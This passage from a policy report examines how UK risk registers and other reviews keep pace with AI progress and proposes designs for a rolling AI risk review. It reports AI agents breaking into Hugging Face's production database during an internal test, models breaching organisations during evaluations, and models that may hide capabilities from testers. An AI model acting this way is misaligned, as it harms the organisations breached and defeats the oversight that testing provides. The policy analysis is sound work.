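The lack of dates also makes it hard to notice when events move faster than officials expected. If open-weight models match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027, as the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects, officials could say that the second short-term trajectory had come true, but nobody could say whether it was early or late.

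A more basic gap is that the CRA's AI entry does not discuss loss of control, the scenario that most needs the document's longer view. The closest the entry comes is a remark that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. Yet when an MP asked Jarvis about loss of control, he pointed to the CRA.

The entry does link AI to acute risks, noting that frontier AI might help someone design a biological weapon or carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks. These links are useful to a department updating its part of the NSRA, but the department would still have to estimate how much AI raises the likelihood of these risks, and by when.

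The CRA is also on a slower timetable than the register. The CRA describes itself as a "snapshot in time" and does not aim to give a regularly updated view. Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced it, wrote that the risks were evolving "every hour, every day" and promised a new edition before the end of the current Parliament. That Parliament can last until July 2029, so the interval between editions could be four years. The CRA's page on the UK government website showed no updates as of March 2026.

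If the task horizon doubled every four months, it would double 12 times in four years, growing by a factor of about 4,000. It grew by a factor of about 23 between the last two registers. By treating AI mainly as a chronic risk, the government looks further ahead but revises its assessment much less often.

A slow timetable would matter less if the long-range analysis stayed true for longer, and some of it probably will. Governments may worry about an AI arms race for decades. But each entry also describes the present, and that description can go out of date quickly. The government seems to have run into this problem when analysing end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. The CRA lists it as a chronic risk but doesn't include an entry for it, explaining that it is "rapidly evolving" and that officials are still reviewing the analysis.

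### A figure that was already old

For example, according to the AI entry, the computing power used to train AI models "currently" doubles every three to four months, an 8- to 16-fold increase each year. The entry's source is a 2023 government review. The figure is close to the 3.4 months that OpenAI calculated for 2012 to 2018, so it may describe a period that ended long before the review.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. The doubling time is then:

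12 / log₂(5) ≈ 5.2 months

The difference between doubling every four months and every five compounds over time. Over the four years that the CRA may have to last, fivefold yearly growth, or doubling about every five months, multiplies training compute by 625. Doubling every four months would multiply it by about 4,000, and every three months by about 65,000. A planner who relied on the CRA's figure would overestimate training compute in 2029 by a factor of at least six.

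The old figure overstates progress in this case, but the entry's description of what AI can do understates it. Its examples of complex tasks are generating content, passing exams and making images from text. Those would have suited a document from early 2023, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a task horizon of two hours on METR's software tasks.

The AI entry's references help to explain this. Eight of the 14 date from 2023 or earlier. The four from 2025 are the National Security Strategy, the government's plan for AI opportunities (cited twice) and a Home Office announcement. None is a study of what the newest models can do. The publication lag for some of the evidence was therefore already about two years when the revision interval began. A 20-year assessment period would not have corrected either mistake.

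### A 30-year period in the United States

American law requires an even longer view. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of that year's defence bill. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send Congress an assessment of threats that could seriously harm human civilisation, including nuclear war, severe pandemics and dangers from emerging technologies, whether deliberate or accidental. Each assessment must contain experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It must also contain a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years.

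The Act sets a period and requires likelihoods, so it avoids two weaknesses of the CRA. But it requires a new assessment only every ten years. If the task horizon doubled every four months, it would double 30 times in that period, growing by a factor of about a billion. This calculation shows how outdated an assessment of AI from the start of the decade could be by the end, though it should not be taken as a forecast.

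RAND carried out the first assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024. It covered AI alongside asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe climate change and pandemics. Ten years is a sensible interval for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but AI changes faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a task horizon of one hour, came out four months after the assessment, and the Act does not require another assessment until about the end of 2033.

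The United States also had a more frequent long-range publication. The National Intelligence Council, which produces analysis for the whole US intelligence community, issued *Global Trends* roughly every four years from 1997. Each edition usually covered the next 15 to 20 years, and the 2021 edition presented five scenarios for 2040. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced she was closing the group that wrote the series. Her office accused the group of promoting a political agenda in its draft of the edition due that year.

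A legal duty makes a long-range assessment harder to abandon. The CRA has no such protection, because its next edition depends on a ministerial promise that a later government could drop.

### Is a 20-year forecast worth having?

Hargreaves objected to long periods because officials know less about the distant future, and AI is an extreme case of this. Forecasts based on doubling times of four and seven months differ by a factor of 86 after five years and about 7,400 after ten. Any detailed description of an AI model in 2046 would be close to guesswork.

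But the likelihood of a catastrophe within the next 20 years can be easier to judge than the likelihood within the next five. Suppose two officials agree that a dangerous capability will arrive and then bring a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. One expects the capability in three years and the other in eight.

| Assessment period | Capability arrives in 3 years | Score | Capability arrives in 8 years | Score |
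|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 3 | 0% | 1 |
| 20 years | 16% | 4 | 11% | 4 |

Two assessors who disagree only about when an AI capability will arrive can give the risk very different scores over five years but the same score over 20. A longer period therefore makes a rating less sensitive to errors about timing, which AI forecasters have often made. It does not help determine whether the capability will ever arrive.

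Looking further ahead could also create false precision. The House of Lords committee found that the uncertainty in a likelihood could span at least a factor of ten, particularly for attacks, even when the NSRA looked only two years ahead. A tenfold uncertainty covers at least two scores on the UK scale. Vallance warned the committee against deciding how much attention a risk deserves directly from its position on the matrix, and giving a single percentage for an AI catastrophe by 2046 would encourage people to do that.

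This is a good reason to avoid a single number, but officials can admit uncertainty without omitting likelihood, which they left out of the CRA. They could give a range, such as 1–20% over 20 years, and add the confidence rating that they already attach to scores in the NSRA. A range that wide would not settle whether AI is more dangerous than a pandemic, but it would show that officials had not dismissed the risk, and readers could check in the next edition whether the range had changed.

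### Do long-range assessments change spending?

The more practical objection is that a government can publish a long-range assessment and then spend nothing on the risks it identifies. The Lords committee pointed out that the UK had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks for a decade and was still unprepared for COVID-19. The government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, in Exercise Cygnus, but failed to put important lessons into practice. It also published a biological security strategy in 2018 that it never fully implemented.

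The committee blamed this partly on government's traditional disincentive to spend money on events that may never happen, although it concluded that prevention is much cheaper than response. It asked for a spending target for resilience. In its response, the UK Government agreed with the principle of investing in resilience and promised further work, but did not set a target.

The CRA has even less connection to spending. Each entry lists ways to reduce the risk, but the CRA states that these are examples and "may not represent current government policy". The examples in the AI entry include the AI Security Institute and a laboratory for AI security research, both of which already existed. The entry does not specify what departments have to do, by when or with what money.

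Long-range studies can still affect spending when the people who control the money have to use them. The Royal Academy of Engineering gives the example of National Grid's electricity system operator, which published four scenarios for Britain's energy system out to 2050. The scenarios differed in how fast the country cut its carbon emissions and how much people changed how they lived. The company used them to inform decisions about investment in the network. It could look for investments that would make sense in several of the scenarios, so it did not have to know which one would happen.

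The scenarios covered a period much longer than five years, but they also had users with money to spend and a specific decision to make. If the government extended the NSRA to 20 years without giving it such users, spending on AI risks might not change.

### Scenarios that leave the date open

Officials could also avoid much of the argument about dates by using conditional scenarios, which ask what would follow if a particular capability arrived. The likelihood of a catastrophe has two parts:

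P(catastrophe) = P(capability arrives) × P(catastrophe, if the capability arrives)

Forecasters disagree most about the first part. In a conditional scenario, officials take the capability as given and work on the second part and the consequences.

They would first describe the capability, such as self-replication, precisely enough to test for it. They would then work out what could happen next, which services would fail and for how long. Finally, they would compare the damage with the country's existing plans and list what the plans lacked.

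For the earlier two-stage example, a register could print both five-year figures, 2.1% while the capability does not exist and 9.5% once it does. People who expect the capability next year and people who expect it in 2050 would disagree about the first figure but could agree on the second. Officials would also have a rating ready when the capability arrived, instead of having to wait for the next edition.

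Engineers and officials already do similar things. Teams in the chemical industry use what the academy calls "What if?" analysis, in which they state the problem, imagine the possible losses and gains, and decide which of the resulting risks matter. The academy also proposed replacing the register's matrix of impact against likelihood with one of impact against preparedness. It tried the idea on a flood scenario with a group that included staff from the environment department and the Environment Agency, and recommended a pilot on a single risk.

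The UK government includes a simple version in the CRA's advice to organisations. They choose several chronic risks, write a short scenario that combines them, and follow the consequences from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond. In the sample scenario, criminals use AI to design better ransomware while firms cannot hire enough security staff. Participants discuss what their organisation would do and choose their three most important measures, without having to estimate how likely the scenario is. The exercise includes the dates that are missing from the AI entry, but each organisation has to work out for itself what might happen by each date.

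In their 2022 response, ministers agreed that the NSRA would include more than one scenario for a risk where the alternatives would have different impacts and need a different response. A department could use this to add an AI scenario beside an existing one. For example, a cyber attack on telecommunications could have a second version in which the attacker is a self-copying model.

Conditional scenarios have weaknesses too. The academy warns that good scenarios take a lot of data and expert time, that people may find them unrealistic when data are scarce, and that readers may assume the published scenarios are the only possible ones. Officials could also imagine any number of capabilities, so they would have to choose a few, and they could hardly do so without some idea of which were likely.

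The date matters again when somebody has to pay for preparations. Officials need to know whether a preparation would take longer than the warning they are likely to get. According to the estimate Haigh cited, open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier. If a dangerous cyber capability first appeared in a model with good safeguards, a hospital might have that long before criminals could use it freely. The hospital could safely wait until the capability appeared to start a three-month training programme, but it would have to start replacing its old computers years earlier, without knowing when the capability would arrive. Even the training would start on time only if somebody was testing new models often enough to notice the capability and had a way to tell the hospital.

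## How well do the faster reviews already in use keep up?

The UK government already tests new AI models as they appear, and it has changed the NSRA so that departments can reassess a risk without waiting for the next full edition. Other governments and the AI companies also have faster reviews, some with deadlines as short as a day. These reviews only help a hospital or a water company if the findings reach emergency planners in time for them to act.

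### How the dynamic NSRA works

The UK government used to assess every risk in one large exercise. The Cabinet Office says the assessment finalised in autumn 2022 used 25,000 pieces of data. Under the new dynamic process, departments respond to new evidence and reassess individual risks "as frequently as needed" (*National Risk Register*, 2025).

The UK government's July 2025 update for the COVID-19 Inquiry and the Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report describe who does what in risk reviews. The Cabinet Office's COBR Directorate, which also coordinates the response to emergencies, continuously watches for new dangers. The department that owns a risk rescores it, and standing groups of outside experts challenge the result. The government had set up five such groups by July 2025 and planned three more by early 2026. Departments are meant to enter their changes in the Risk and Insight Navigator,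 a digital version of the NSRA, but in mid-2025 only Cabinet Office teams could use it.

A reassessment can lead to action before the public hears about it. If the impact of a risk rises substantially, the UK government makes that risk a priority for a national exercise. The boards that oversee catastrophic risks can also take problems to a committee of ministers, the National Security Council (Resilience). The government updates the public register last, and promises only to do so "at appropriate intervals".

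Neither progress report defines how much new evidence is enough to start a reassessment. The government does have thresholds for responding to emergencies, because its internal plan for each catastrophic risk indicates when the Cabinet Office should take charge. A similar threshold for reassessment might be a model solving AISI's hardest cyber range. Without one, the pace of the dynamic NSRA's rolling review depends on officials' judgment, and a department that is busy or unconvinced of the need for change can leave an old rating in place.

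Departments also still update risks in cycles, with one early in 2025 and the next starting in June. If they have kept to that pace, they could reassess a risk about every six months. A task horizon that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of about 3 in that time, compared with 23 in the 18 months between registers. However, neither progress report lists which risks departments reassessed in each cycle, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone looked again at AI.

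The method changes more slowly than the ratings. By 2025, departments had guidance on the alternative scenarios that ministers had agreed to include, but the government then began reviewing the whole method, partly to make more use of multiple scenarios. The Cabinet Office expects to apply the results from 2027.

Reporting on exercises also takes time. The government tested its pandemic plans in Exercise PEGASUS in autumn 2025 and aims to report on it in winter 2026. It warns that findings from its largest exercises may take up to 12 months to publish.

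### AI in the July 2026 register

The government added seven risks to the register on 14 July 2026 and removed one, disruption to Russian gas supplies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). This fits the totals of 89 risks in 2025 and 95 in 2026 given in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) by BCI, a professional body for business continuity. But the government's announcement, guide and progress report together name eight additions, so one of the eight may be a new version of an older entry.

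| New entry | Reason the government gave | Cause of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Reliance on vulnerable technology; spread of AI | Attackers |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Reported attacks on the water sector; spread of AI | Attackers |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Spread of AI | Attackers |
| Digital resilience failure | Global IT outage of July 2024 | Technical failure |
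| Disruption to data infrastructure | Reliance on vulnerable technology | Accident or technical failure |
| Interference in democracy | New and emerging threats | Domestic or foreign interference |
| Disruption to the criminal justice system | Pressure on essential services | Sudden strain on the system |
| Damage to the gas transmission network | Pressure on essential services | Accident |

Ministers linked the three new cyber attack entries only loosely to AI. Their announcement places the entries "amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence", but does not say that AI caused the additions. Darren Jones, Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, added that AI gives criminals new ways to carry out attacks. The guide does not say whether AI played a part in the reported attacks that led to the water entry.

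The scenarios are fairly conventional. Infosecurity Magazine describes the data infrastructure scenario as a sophisticated attack on one or more data centres that several companies share. Attackers steal data, recovery takes days to weeks, and some information takes years to restore. In the water scenario, an attacker installs destructive malware in a water company's control systems. The disruption affects a large population and can take months to fix. Both scenarios score 4 for likelihood (5–25%) and 3 for impact, with up to 200 deaths. The magazine calls this likelihood "highly unlikely", but the government labels the same score "High".

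None of the new scenarios that the government and Infosecurity Magazine describe involves an AI system acting without authorisation. AI appears instead as a chronic risk and as a tool that helps attackers. The government's list of the most significant risks doesn't include an AI system acting on its own either.

The second role at least lets officials account for AI progress without adding an entry. If better models make an attack on a water company more likely, the department can raise the likelihood score for that attack. But readers see only the final score, so they cannot tell whether officials thought AI had doubled the likelihood or barely changed it, or which models they considered.

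### How long events take to reach the register

The July 2024 outage gives a rough measure of how quickly the register responds to events. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The January 2025 register had no entry for digital resilience failure, and one appeared almost exactly two years after the outage.

The government was quicker to use the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which it added to its existing power outage scenario in less than 15 months. Adding evidence to an existing entry is probably easier than creating a new one, because a department does not have to show that the risk is different from all the others. An AI system acting without authorisation would need a new entry, or at least a new scenario within an existing one.

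Two examples are too few to establish a typical delay, and they measure delay only in the public register. Officials may have added the digital failure to the classified NSRA much earlier. Local resilience forums, the groups of emergency services and other bodies that plan for emergencies in each area, can use the NSRA, so they may not have had to wait for the public register. Most businesses and charities, however, cannot see the NSRA.

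Even among organisations with staff who plan for disruption, BCI found that only just over 40% use national or industry risk registers to look for new threats. They more often rely on their own assessments. Many would therefore not notice a delay in the register, and a faster one would warn only some of them sooner.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 register came out the day after OpenAI's agents ended their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI described the attack in a technical report in August. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the agents gained access to Hugging Face's production database, which holds the data for its live service.

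| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 14 July | The UK publishes its register | 1 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 7 |
| 4 September | Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asks the government about the attack | 53 |
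| 12 October | The government announces preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI | 91 |

The attack's absence from the July register is evidence of a lag rather than a mistake. Officials could not have included it, because Hugging Face had not yet disclosed it and OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were involved. A break-in at one American company would also not meet the UK's test for a national emergency, which requires serious national consequences.

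After the attack, any department that had rejected such a scenario as too speculative had good reason to reconsider. The UK government's web page for the register lists no update after 14 July. Officials may have changed the classified assessment, but they do not have to announce such changes.

Some delays happen before any government review can begin. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The earliest breach happened about three months before the register came out. Unless Anthropic had told the government privately, an official who checked the evidence on AI every week from April to July would not have known about the breaches until that disclosure. More frequent reviews cannot take account of incidents that the developer has not noticed or reported.

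Other parts of government responded faster than the register could. In August Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the incidents "a serious reminder of the risks" and warned that detecting a problem after the fact would not be enough. In October the government promised to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, according to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) from WAM, the Emirates' state news agency. The new risks ministers had published three months earlier did not include an entry for this kind of event.

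Cyber attacks have also given officials a reason to reassess the risks. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take some services offline, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

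Part of the rise may come from better detection or reporting, and only some attacks are AI-assisted. But the NCSC now says the country should be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, the same period over which the register rates attacks. If the dynamic process works as the government describes, departments should be reassessing the cyber entries now.

### Faster reviews of AI

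Several reviews cover only AI, and the International AI Safety Report has the widest scope. Governments asked for it at the first AI safety summit in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and AISI hosts the team that coordinates it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Even a yearly report written by leading experts can be out of date when it appears. Work on the January 2025 International AI Safety Report stopped on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced test results for o3 that were much better than those of earlier models, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had to add a note about them. The panel later began to publish shorter Key Updates between editions, releasing one on capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards in November.

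These reports summarise scientific evidence and do not make policy recommendations. They also do not rate the likelihood of a national emergency on the UK's scale, so a department would have to turn their findings into a rating.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is closer to the NSRA because it is part of the same government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, draws on tests that began in November 2023. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute's purpose was to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

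The trends report's doubling time for cyber tasks was out of date by February 2026, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. AISI also publishes results for individual models, and these results follow new releases more closely than a report that combines two years of tests.

AISI needs the developer's permission to test a model before release. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In October, ITPro reported that AISI again had early access to major US models. WAM attributes this to work with both the developers and the US government, so how quickly the UK's best source of evidence can work depends partly on decisions in another country.

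When developers release a model, they usually publish their own review of it, called a system card, which describes the model's test results and safeguards. They can finish one quickly because they have full access to the model, but they also choose the tests and have a commercial interest in the result. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also committed the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. These reports assess the overall danger from its models and its measures against that danger, so they are closer to a national risk assessment than system cards are.

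The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes reporting more regular. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if a change undermines its reasons for considering a model safe. It must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A first report is due within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

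California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. By default they do this every three months, but they can propose another reasonable schedule.

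A US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for federal access to unreleased frontier models for up to 30 days before developers give them to other trusted partners, according to an article in the National Law Review. The article calls this a requirement but also describes a voluntary framework that does not amount to a permit system. Thirty days is the maximum, so a review could be much shorter.

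| Review | Interval or deadline | What starts it | Who writes it | Route into a national assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | About a year | The calendar | Independent experts | No formal route; published for all governments |
| Its Key Updates | Two in autumn 2025 | Important new evidence | The same panel | No formal route |
| AISI trends report | First edition December 2025 | Results from many tests | AISI | Available to UK departments; no published duty to use it |
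| AISI model tests | Varies | A new model | AISI | Advice to ministers and the NCSC |
| System cards | Usually with each release | A new model | The developer | Only if officials read them |
| Anthropic's risk reports | 3 to 6 months | The calendar | Anthropic | Only if officials read them |
| EU code, model reports | At least every 6 months for the most capable models | The calendar or a material change | The developer | EU AI Office |
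| EU code, incidents | 2 to 15 days | A serious incident | The developer | EU AI Office |
| SB 53, incidents | 24 hours or 15 days | A critical safety incident | The developer | California; the state may inform the federal government |
| SB 53, internal use | 3 months by default | The calendar | Large developers | California |
| US executive order | Up to 30 days' access | A planned release | US government testers | US federal government |

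Nearly all of these intervals are shorter than the 18 months between UK registers, and several are shorter than one doubling of the task horizon. But the reviews are only weakly connected to the NSRA. The UK left the EU in 2020 and has no automatic right to see reports sent to the AI Office or to California, so it may have to wait until another government shares them or the developer publishes the facts.

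Fast deadlines also apply only to incidents that fit the definitions. If both rules had covered the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had to report it by 25 July under the EU's five-day rule and by 4 August under California's 15-day rule, counting from the day it traced the attack to its agents. But it is unclear whether either rule applied. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. The EU code was written mainly for models on the European market, and OpenAI's agents were in an internal test.

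The Bank of England assesses threats to the UK financial system about every six months. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, found that recent advances in frontier AI had increased cyber and operational risks to financial stability. The previous edition had come out in December. The Bank covers AI alongside debt, share prices and war, so a broad national assessment can evidently revise its view of AI twice a year without becoming a separate AI review.

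### Has speed changed any decisions?

The clearest British example followed the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 15 April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Jarvis warned business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models could do work that had once required rare expertise. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* links the letter to AISI's findings.

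Businesses thus received a warning 90 days before the register came out with its new cyber scenarios. But the decision was a small one, because the letter imposed no new duty and cost the government very little. Computing notes that the letter also repeated earlier calls for company boards to take responsibility for cyber security, so AISI's results probably affected the timing and urgency of the advice more than its content.

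In the United States, a review that took weeks may have changed a larger decision by stopping a release. According to the National Law Review, developers had to withdraw models in June and July for national security reasons under the June executive order, after releasing them to a small group. But the article does not name the models or explain how an order that requires no permit could force a company to withdraw one.

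Getting information quickly has had less effect on reporting rules in the UK. Within a week of the attack on Hugging Face, the public knew about it and OpenAI had found its probable cause. In a September letter published by the UK Parliament, the committee asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. In October, ministers promised to look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

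Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that a reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an attack. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make these operators report serious attacks within 24 hours. Information about attacks in the UK would then arrive sooner, but the bill would not make a developer disclose that its agents had escaped from a test.

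Narayan said the government would legislate "wherever necessary", and three months is a short time to write a good law. Ministers also had to consider how a British rule would affect companies based mostly in the United States. The delay may therefore have been reasonable, but it happened even though the evidence arrived quickly.

AISI gave its most serious warning so far in a letter to Prime Minister Burnham, which he cited on 30 November. The institute wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained "highly uncertain". Burnham responded by seeking an international agreement on AI, which he hopes leaders will sign at the G20 summit in November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. If the task horizon doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold before the summit.

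## How could a rolling AI risk review be designed, and what would it cost?

Several existing AI reviews are fast enough to keep up with the technology, but the UK has no public rule requiring a department to change or defend its NSRA rating when one of them finds something new. A rolling AI risk review could connect those findings to the ratings. Most proposals for something similar are American and were written for Congress or a regulator rather than for a national risk register.

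### Proposals that name an interval or a trigger

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, contains the fullest proposal. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published it in November 2025. They argue that AI changes much faster than the usual policy cycle. President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan in January 2025 and received it 180 days later. In that time, the task horizon of the best models nearly tripled.

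Egan and colleagues want a working group, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, to report to Congress every quarter, and more often if the risks grow. Each report would cover the state of AI progress, what agencies were doing about the risks, how much risk remained and what Congress should do. Congress could also set "triggers", specific developments that would require a more detailed report. The proposal combines a rolling review with event-triggered reviews, but the listed contents do not include an estimate of likelihood that could be compared with the likelihood of a flood.

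*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that the largest developers send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research and how well people are supervising it. Developers would also have to report any material change within four business days. ARI chose this subject because automated research is the capability most likely to make AI advance too fast for any fixed review cycle. An incident report or a whistleblower could also prompt government examiners to inspect a company between scheduled reviews.

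The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The roughly five largest would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. ARI's plan and the bill would both produce rolling reviews of companies. Somebody would still have to work out what the findings meant for a country's hospitals and water supply.

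Other proposals support a rolling review but do not ask for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* is a briefing booklet from a project with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It recommends that governments track a few early-warning indicators, such as how long AI can work unaided and how much AI research it carries out, and tie them to decision points, but it does not specify a review interval. The project's full report, the Federation's *Converging Risks* (2026), adds that policymakers cannot avoid making forecasts about AI but can make them more explicit and easier to revise.

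Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on the Canadian scenarios workshop recommends that scientists help define capability thresholds above which developers would need permission to build a system. A government could use the same thresholds to start a risk review, but the recommendations in the report's summary use them to restrict AI and set no timetable for reassessing it. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, calls for ways to "rapidly evaluate and adapt frameworks", and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that update standards as evidence arrives. Neither call specifies how often this should happen or what should trigger it.

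Specialists have tended to leave this question for later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) covers the process from planning to mitigation but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the work manageable. Anyone designing a review for the UK would therefore have to combine parts of these proposals with the procedure departments already follow.

### Fixed short intervals

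In the simplest design, the calendar starts the review. On a set date every three or six months, officials would go through the same steps:

1. AISI sends departments a summary of new test results, reported incidents and open-weight releases.
2. Each department that owns an AI-related risk records whether the evidence changes its view of attackers' capability, the country's vulnerability or the likely damage.
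3. If it does, the department rescores the risk and a standing group of outside experts challenges the new score.
4. The Cabinet Office publishes the old and new scores with the date of each judgement, even if nothing has changed.

The main advantage is that nobody has to decide that a review is necessary. Plans without a firm review date can go unrevised for years. Egan and colleagues note that the US government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantively revise it for eight years, although cyber threats changed greatly in that time. Officials drafted an update in late 2024 but had not finalized it by November 2025.

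Much of the evidence would come from AISI. Developers also run their own tests, and their safety policies commonly say when and how often they will do so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Officials could time their reviews to follow those tests.

A fixed schedule fails when something important happens just after a review. With quarterly reviews, a surprise would go unreviewed for about six weeks on average, and three months at worst. Reviews can also become routine. After several quarters without much news, a busy department may copy its last answer, and readers would find it hard to tell this from a real judgement that nothing had changed.

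### Event-triggered review

In an event-triggered review, officials define the triggering events in advance, name the person who decides whether one has happened, and set a deadline for reassessing the risks it affects. For cyber attacks, they might choose three triggers: a model solves a particular cyber range in most of its attempts, an open-weight model does the same, and an AI system acting without authorisation disrupts an essential service. After an event, only the departments responsible for the affected risks would have to act.

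The triggers could be public even though the NSRA is classified. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI* cites export controls as a precedent. For decades the US government published the thresholds, such as encryption key length, but kept its assessment methods secret. If the triggers were published, outsiders could see when one had been met and ask what the department had done about it.

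The evidence would come from testers, developers, victims and whistleblowers, so the review would fail if none of them noticed or reported the event. A model might also hide what it can do. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists warns that tests before release become less reliable if models can change their behaviour during testing.

Defining the trigger event is also difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposals for federal rules and finds that methods of measurement, definitions of thresholds and the institutions to assess companies are much less developed than other parts. Policymakers would have to build most of them. Even a good threshold may trigger a review too late. A model solved AISI's Zero Energy range the first time AISI used the range. If solving it had been a trigger,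 officials would have learned that the capability existed but had no warning that it was close.

Triggers can also miss gradual changes. If banks slowly hand more decisions to AI, the payments system may become much more vulnerable without any single event that anyone would think to define as a trigger.

### A standing forecasting panel

A government could also recruit a permanent panel of forecasters and subject experts who revise their estimates whenever they change their minds. Officials would first turn each risk into a precise question, such as "Will an AI-assisted attack cut off the water supply of at least 100,000 people in the UK before July 2028?" They would then compare the panel's median estimate with the department's rating. If the rating were 1–5% and the panel's median stayed above 5% for two months, the department would have to raise its rating or explain why it disagreed.

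A panel would respond to both gradual and sudden changes, and its members could use any evidence they found relevant. This approach also fits the Federation of American Scientists' call for revisable forecasts and the Centre for Future Generations' call for "specific, quantified projections."

A permanent panel is the least tested design. The Australian exercise reported in The Strategist used the UK's method only once. The Delphi panel that estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 lost about a fifth of its members in three months, so a permanent panel would probably have to pay people to stay.

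The choice of members could largely determine the review's estimate. The 60-fold gap between the Delphi panel's highest estimate and those from the forecasting tournaments amounts to more than two columns on the UK scale. Checking past forecasts would normally show which group to trust, but that takes a very long time for rare disasters. If a panel gives ten separate disasters a 2% chance each when the true chance is 10%, there is still about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them happens and the panel looks well calibrated.

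Officials could partly solve this by adding questions that resolve sooner and more often, such as whether an open-weight model will solve a given cyber range by the end of the year. A panel that answered those questions well would deserve more trust in its forecasts about technology, though it might still misjudge how the technology leads to harm.

Combining the designs makes sense because they fail in different circumstances. A trigger can deal with a sudden jump, and a fixed date makes officials look for gradual changes that set off no trigger. Egan and colleagues combine the two, as does ARI. A panel would be most useful as an outside check on the departments' scores, at least until it had a record that people could judge.

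### How long can the interval be?

Planners could set the interval by deciding how much growth in AI capability they will tolerate before they reassess a risk. Call that growth k, so k = 4 means they will accept a judgement until capability has grown fourfold. If capability doubles every d months, it takes d × log₂(k) months to grow that much. Some of that time has already passed when a judgement comes out, so the publication lag has to be subtracted:

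longest interval = d × log₂(k) − publication lag

With k = 4, a four-month doubling time and a three-month lag, the longest interval is 4 × 2 − 3 = 5 months. With a seven-month doubling time, it is 7 × 2 − 3 = 11 months.

| Growth tolerated | Publication lag | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | None short enough | 1 month | 4 months |
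| 4-fold | 3 months | 1 month | 5 months | 11 months |
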